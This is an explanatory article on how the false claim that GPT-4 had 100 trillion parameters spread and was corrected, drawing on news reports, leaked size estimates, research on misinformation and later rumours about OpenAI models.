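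It is hard to tell how much of the blame Romero deserves. The posts he described rarely named a source, so the chart can't be traced to his article, and Fridman later claimed to be the chart's source himself. The best evidence for Romero's influence is a comment under the essay, in which the writer of the newsletter *Why Try AI?* admitted to having spread the number. The writer had possibly seen it first in Romero's article and then many times as an infographic, and had just corrected three old posts. This is only one person, who was unsure of the order of events, but the comment shows how the article and the chart could reinforce each other.

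Romero expected people who believed the chart to feel let down by the real GPT-4. He thought widespread disappointment could contribute to an "AI winter", a period in which investors and the public lose interest in the field, though he considered this unlikely.

Romero did not apologise for choosing exciting subjects. He argued that nobody would read him if he wrote only about dull topics, or criticised AI without acknowledging what was good about it, and that attractive topics were fine as long as he treated them with integrity. His own figures give this some support. The April 2022 article in which he withdrew the 100-trillion claim had about 200,000 views. Readers came for news of GPT-4, and far fewer would surely have opened the article under a headline such as "A Correction".

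### Why the correction did not stop the chart

Romero wrote that the chart spread because people posting about AI after ChatGPT's release had much to gain from attention, and because readers did not check where the number came from. He had been convinced that readers would trace the number to his 2021 article, see the notice at the top and go on to the newer information. Few did, he wrote, or perhaps they did and preferred the more exciting version. He also wrote that "we're lazy" in how we build up our knowledge.

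The first cause fits the timing well. The chart spread much further once ChatGPT had made the subject popular, although the number had not changed and no new evidence for it had appeared. The second cause is less convincing, because Romero complained that the posts lacked sources. A reader who saw the chart on LinkedIn had no link to follow, and a Google search for the number could lead back to his unchanged 2021 headline.

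Low readership of the correction can't be the whole explanation either, since the correction had drawn more views than the original article. The two tweets had 25 times as many views as the correction, but the comparison is rough because Twitter counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, while Medium counts one when someone opens the article. It still suggests that the correction mostly missed the people who later saw the chart. Much of the correction's audience was already interested in GPT-4 in 2022, and the chart reached newcomers in 2023.

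Research on false news partly supports Romero's account. In *The Spread of True and False News Online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) studied about 126,000 chains of retweets from 2006 to 2017, involving about 3 million people. Each chain began with a story that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had judged true or false. False stories were 70 percent more likely than true ones to be retweeted, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The false stories were also more novel, and people replied to them with more surprise and disgust. A model hundreds of times larger than the last one is certainly surprising, and people have little reason to tweet about one of roughly the expected size.

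But the three researchers compared false stories with unrelated true ones, not with corrections of the same claims, and they did not vary novelty in an experiment to see whether it caused the retweets. Their sample included only stories that fact-checkers had thought worth investigating, many of them political. Their study cannot show that surprise made the chart spread, or how much of its reach came from ChatGPT's popularity.

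*Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) examined about 40,000 posts on X, formerly Twitter, for which users had proposed a fact-checking note. The platform displays a note under a post when enough users with differing views rate it as helpful. The researchers estimated what would have happened without the note by combining the records of similar posts that never received one. Reposts fell by nearly half once a note appeared, but by about 11 percent over the whole life of a post. Together, these figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the reposts expected without a note came before the note appeared.

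These are averages for posts on one platform, so we can't use them to determine how a note would have affected the chart, which also spread on LinkedIn and Reddit. But they are some evidence that a correction works best when it is attached to the false post and arrives early. Romero's notice was on an old Medium article, which people didn't need to open to share the chart. By the time he wrote his essay, he and others were replying directly to people who repeated the claim. These replies put the correction where readers of the claim could see it, but each reply covered only one post.

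## After GPT-4's release, March 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 without revealing its size. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cited competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the number of parameters, the hardware, the training compute and the make-up of the training data. The report included a graph of how accurately much smaller models had predicted GPT-4's loss, but the horizontal axis showed compute as a fraction of GPT-4's total, so readers could not work out the actual amount. The OpenAI researchers who spoke to Fortune about the release did not disclose the model's size either.

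### Reported figures

Ten days later, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) gave the first widely quoted figure. It said in one sentence, without citing a source, that GPT-4 has 1 trillion parameters. Semafor had spoken to eight people about Musk's break with OpenAI, but didn't say whether any of them had supplied the number. The Decoder then reported that Semafor had the figure from eight anonymous sources, which made it sound much better supported than it was.

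Users in the online discussion *GPT-4 Specs* tried to estimate the model's size themselves. One assumed that each copy of GPT-4 ran on a single Nvidia machine with eight chips, which could hold at most 343 billion parameters at two bytes each. Another applied the Chinchilla result to an outside estimate of the training compute and got about 400 billion. The first method fails if OpenAI spread each copy over several machines. The second underestimates the total for a mixture of experts, because training compute depends only on the parameters in use.

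Later reports described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts. On 20 June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that it consisted of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the AI software project PyTorch, replied that he "might have heard the same", according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). Chintala added that people passed such information around without wanting to say it aloud. He and Hotz may therefore have heard it from the same person, in which case his reply adds little evidence for the claim.

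Three weeks later the research firm SemiAnalysis published a longer account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). It reported that GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters and used only some of them at a time. A chip must read every parameter in use from memory for each new token. Patel and Wong calculated that eight of Nvidia's newest chips could not do this for a dense model with a trillion parameters fast enough to suit the quickest human readers. Yet OpenAI managed human reading speed on older chips, for six cents per thousand tokens. This is a good reason to think that a model of that size must be a mixture of experts, but Patel and Wong relied on unnamed sources for the size itself.

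Their article was behind a paywall, but its details soon leaked. The Decoder listed them as about 1.8 trillion parameters, 16 experts of about 111 billion each, 13 trillion training tokens and a training cost of about $63 million. Sixteen experts of that size come to 1.78 trillion parameters, so the two accounts agree on the total but not on how OpenAI divided it. Altman said training cost more than $100 million, though he may have counted more than the final training run.

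The figure of 1.76 trillion is the best available estimate, and OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed or replaced it. As late as 10 August 2026, a Chinese news article about GPT-6, 凤凰网's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), presented GPT-4's size as an industry guess. The article also mentions a post, shared by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, dating the end of GPT-4's training to 8 August 2022. If that is right, OpenAI had known the exact number for five months when Altman dismissed the chart.

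### How the predictions did

If the estimate of 1.76 trillion parameters is right, the 100-trillion claim was about 57 times too high. Romero's second prediction, in 2022, was closer, but the top of its range, 280 billion, was still about six times too low.

| Romero's expectation in April 2022 | Outcome | Basis for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 175 to 280 billion parameters | About 1.76 trillion | Unofficial reports |
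| Dense model | Mixture of experts | Unofficial reports |
| Text only | Accepts text and images, produces text | OpenAI |
| About 5 trillion training tokens, if OpenAI followed the Chinchilla result | About 13 trillion | Leaked details |
| 10 to 20 times GPT-3's training compute | At least 55 times | Calculated from leaked details |
| Better aligned with users' intentions | Raters preferred its answers to GPT-3.5's on 70 percent of prompts | OpenAI |

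The compute figure follows from the six-operations rule. In the leaked description, two of the 16 experts work on each token, so at least 222 billion parameters are in use:

6 × 2.22 × 10¹¹ × 1.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The same description makes Romero's size estimate look more accurate than the total does. A model that uses 222 billion parameters on each token, plus whatever parts the experts share, does roughly as much computation per token as a dense model in his range. He deserves little credit for this, because he had predicted a dense model. In 2021 Altman had expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than GPT-3, but by total parameters it was apparently ten times larger. He may have been thinking of the parameters used on each token, or OpenAI may have changed its plans. Romero had also attributed to Altman the prediction that GPT-4 would be text-only. Altman was right to reject the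 100 trillion figure, but his other remarks about the unfinished model were less reliable.

A model with 100 trillion parameters would also have been very hard to offer to the public. At two bytes each, the parameters would fill the memory of 2,500 80-gigabyte chips. According to the leaked description, each copy of GPT-4 ran on 128 chips.

### Fridman's account of the chart

Six days after the release, Altman discussed the chart on Lex Fridman's podcast. He remembered it as "the big purple circle" and said he didn't know where it had come from. Fridman told him it was from a presentation Fridman had given soon after GPT-3's release, about GPT-3 and the number of synapses in the brain. He explained that a journalist had taken a snapshot, and people then read the picture as a statement of what GPT-4 was going to be. Fridman said he should have called the model "GPT-N" and that he felt "horrible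 about it".

Altman didn't think the parameter count mattered in any serious way. He compared the interest in it to the competition over processor speeds in the 1990s and 2000s. People once cared how many gigahertz a computer had, he said, but few now know the figure for their own phone, because they care about what the phone can do.

The presentation was almost certainly Fridman's August 2020 video about the hypothetical "GPT-4HB". His account has some independent support. Karhade's *What is GPT-4 (and When?)*, an article from before the release, used a picture comparing GPT-3, GPT-4 and the human brain and credited it to Fridman's YouTube channel. So at least one writer had taken such a picture from Fridman and dropped the "HB". But Fridman did not name the journalist, and one caption is not enough to establish that every version of the chart came from his video.

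Romero had by then also taken part of the blame, and his admission is compatible with Fridman's. Fridman linked the number with the name GPT-4 a year before Feldman did in WIRED, but in a thought experiment about a network the size of a brain. Romero repeated Feldman's figure as a forecast about the model OpenAI was building. Høiberg's tweet and the others like it were also about the real model and its coming launch, so they are much closer to Romero's headline than to anything in Fridman's video. One participant in *GPT-4 Specs* likewise blamed "Newsletter writers" for starting the memes, without naming any.

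Romero's article may still have made little difference. At least one forum user had mistaken Fridman's illustration for a statement about GPT-4 within a week, and someone else could have done the same and drawn the chart from it. The earliest dated copy of the chart would help to settle this. A copy from before Feldman's interviews in August 2021 would rule out both him and Romero as its inspiration. A copy from 2022 would leave both explanations open, and the sources named in the first posts would then matter more, but most of the known posts name none. The journalist's snapshot would also help, if anyone could find it.

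On present evidence, the picture probably came from Fridman, but Feldman and Romero did more to convince people that it described a real product.

### The number in scholarly papers

Researchers continued to cite very large figures for GPT-4 after its release. *adaptMLLM* (March 2024), a paper on machine translation, correctly notes that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size, but adds that other sources had estimated around 100 trillion parameters. It cites the website of the company AX Semantics, accessed in November 2023, five months after the reports of 1.76 trillion. *Enhancing Neural Machine Translation of Low-Resource Languages*, from the same month as *adaptMLLM*, contains an identical sentence, so this is probably a single mistake that was repeated. It gives the exact source as a post on the company's blog about the differences between GPT-4 and GPT-3.

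A larger number appeared in medical research. *AE-GPT*, by Li, Li and colleagues, published in PLOS ONE on 21 March 2024, tested how well language models could pick out side effects from reports about flu vaccines. The paper said GPT-4 had grown "by a factor of 1000" to 170 trillion parameters, which is 97 times the reported size. Its source was *GPT-4 vs. GPT-3.5*, a preprint that Koubaa had posted on 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4's release. The figure may have come from multiplying GPT-3's size by a thousand and rounding, but this is a guess.

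*VaxBot-HPV*, a September 2024 paper about a chatbot that answers questions on the HPV vaccine, repeats the 170 trillion figure as fact. A third medical paper, *Evaluating prompt engineering on GPT-3.5’s performance in USMLE-style medical calculations*, from July 2024, includes a table that describes GPT-4 as "estimated to have over 10 trillion parameters", without attributing the estimate to anyone.

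These mistakes probably did not affect the results. Li and colleagues measured the models' accuracy on a set of vaccine reports, and the scores do not depend on the parameter counts given in the paper. Those figures appear in background passages, which authors often assemble quickly and reviewers may not check closely. The introduction to *AE-GPT* also describes Meta's Llama 2 as combining text and images, although it handled only text. Still, a reader who wants a respectable source for GPT-4's size can now find one in a peer-reviewed journal, and few will trace the reference back to a preprint from the month of the release.

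Five papers are too few to show how common the error is, but they show that it outlasted the excitement about the launch, and that some authors gave a figure instead of writing that the parameter count was not disclosed.

Romero handled the next rumour about GPT-4's size more carefully. After Hotz's leak, he warned readers of The Algorithmic Bridge that "this is a rumor" and pointed out that neither Hotz nor Chintala worked at OpenAI. He also noted that Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's Bing and had hinted at the same thing the day before Hotz spoke, had never confirmed it explicitly. Romero had given readers no such warning about Feldman in 2021. The new article's headline was still bolder than its text, announcing that GPT-4's secret "has been revealed".

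### Later rumours about OpenAI

In January 2025 a rumour spread on X that OpenAI had secretly achieved artificial general intelligence. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) traced it to two main sources. OpenAI employees had been posting teasers, which some enthusiasts took as hints of a breakthrough. The writer Gwern Branwen had also suggested that the company's new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could produce training data for better models. He thought OpenAI might be close to AI that improves itself.

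The 100-trillion claim came from Feldman, an outsider who sold chips, whereas this rumour began with teasers from OpenAI's own staff, who were promoting the new models. Altman had also contributed by writing earlier that month that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence. Branwen's part was more like Fridman's, as he offered speculation that other people treated as news.

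The correction was also quicker and easier to find. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, complained on X on 17 January about "vague AI hype" and said that many research problems remained unsolved. Three days later Altman wrote on X, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it", and told people to cut their expectations "100x". Anyone could quote and link to these posts, whereas Altman first denied the 100-trillion claim in a session that nobody was allowed to record. The newer rumour was harder to correct in one respect, because a parameter count is either right or wrong but people disagree about what counts as general intelligence. A believer could accept Altman's statement and still think OpenAI had something very close to it.

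A rumour from the summer of 2026 more closely resembles the original claim, because it also concerns the size of the next GPT. Leakers on X said that GPT-6 would have about 10 trillion parameters, more than five times the estimate for GPT-4. 凤凰网 marked the figure as a rumour in its headline, and part of the article considers what would follow if it were true. Elsewhere the article states the figure as fact and infers that the model will have unimaginable powers of reasoning. Romero's headline had likewise presented someone else's uncertain remark as fact.

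People still rely on leaks for such models because their developers do not publish the numbers. In 2026, as in 2023, the developers who reliably reveal parameter counts are those who release their models for download, since anyone with the files can count the parameters. Meta and the French company Mistral have both done this. The research group Epoch AI lists Meta's Llama 3.3 at 70 billion parameters and Mistral Large 2 at 123 billion. Both are smaller than GPT-3 and score better overall on benchmarks than the original GPT-4. For closed models such as OpenAI's main GPT series, Epoch AI's researchers have to guess from how fast the model runs and how much the company charges.
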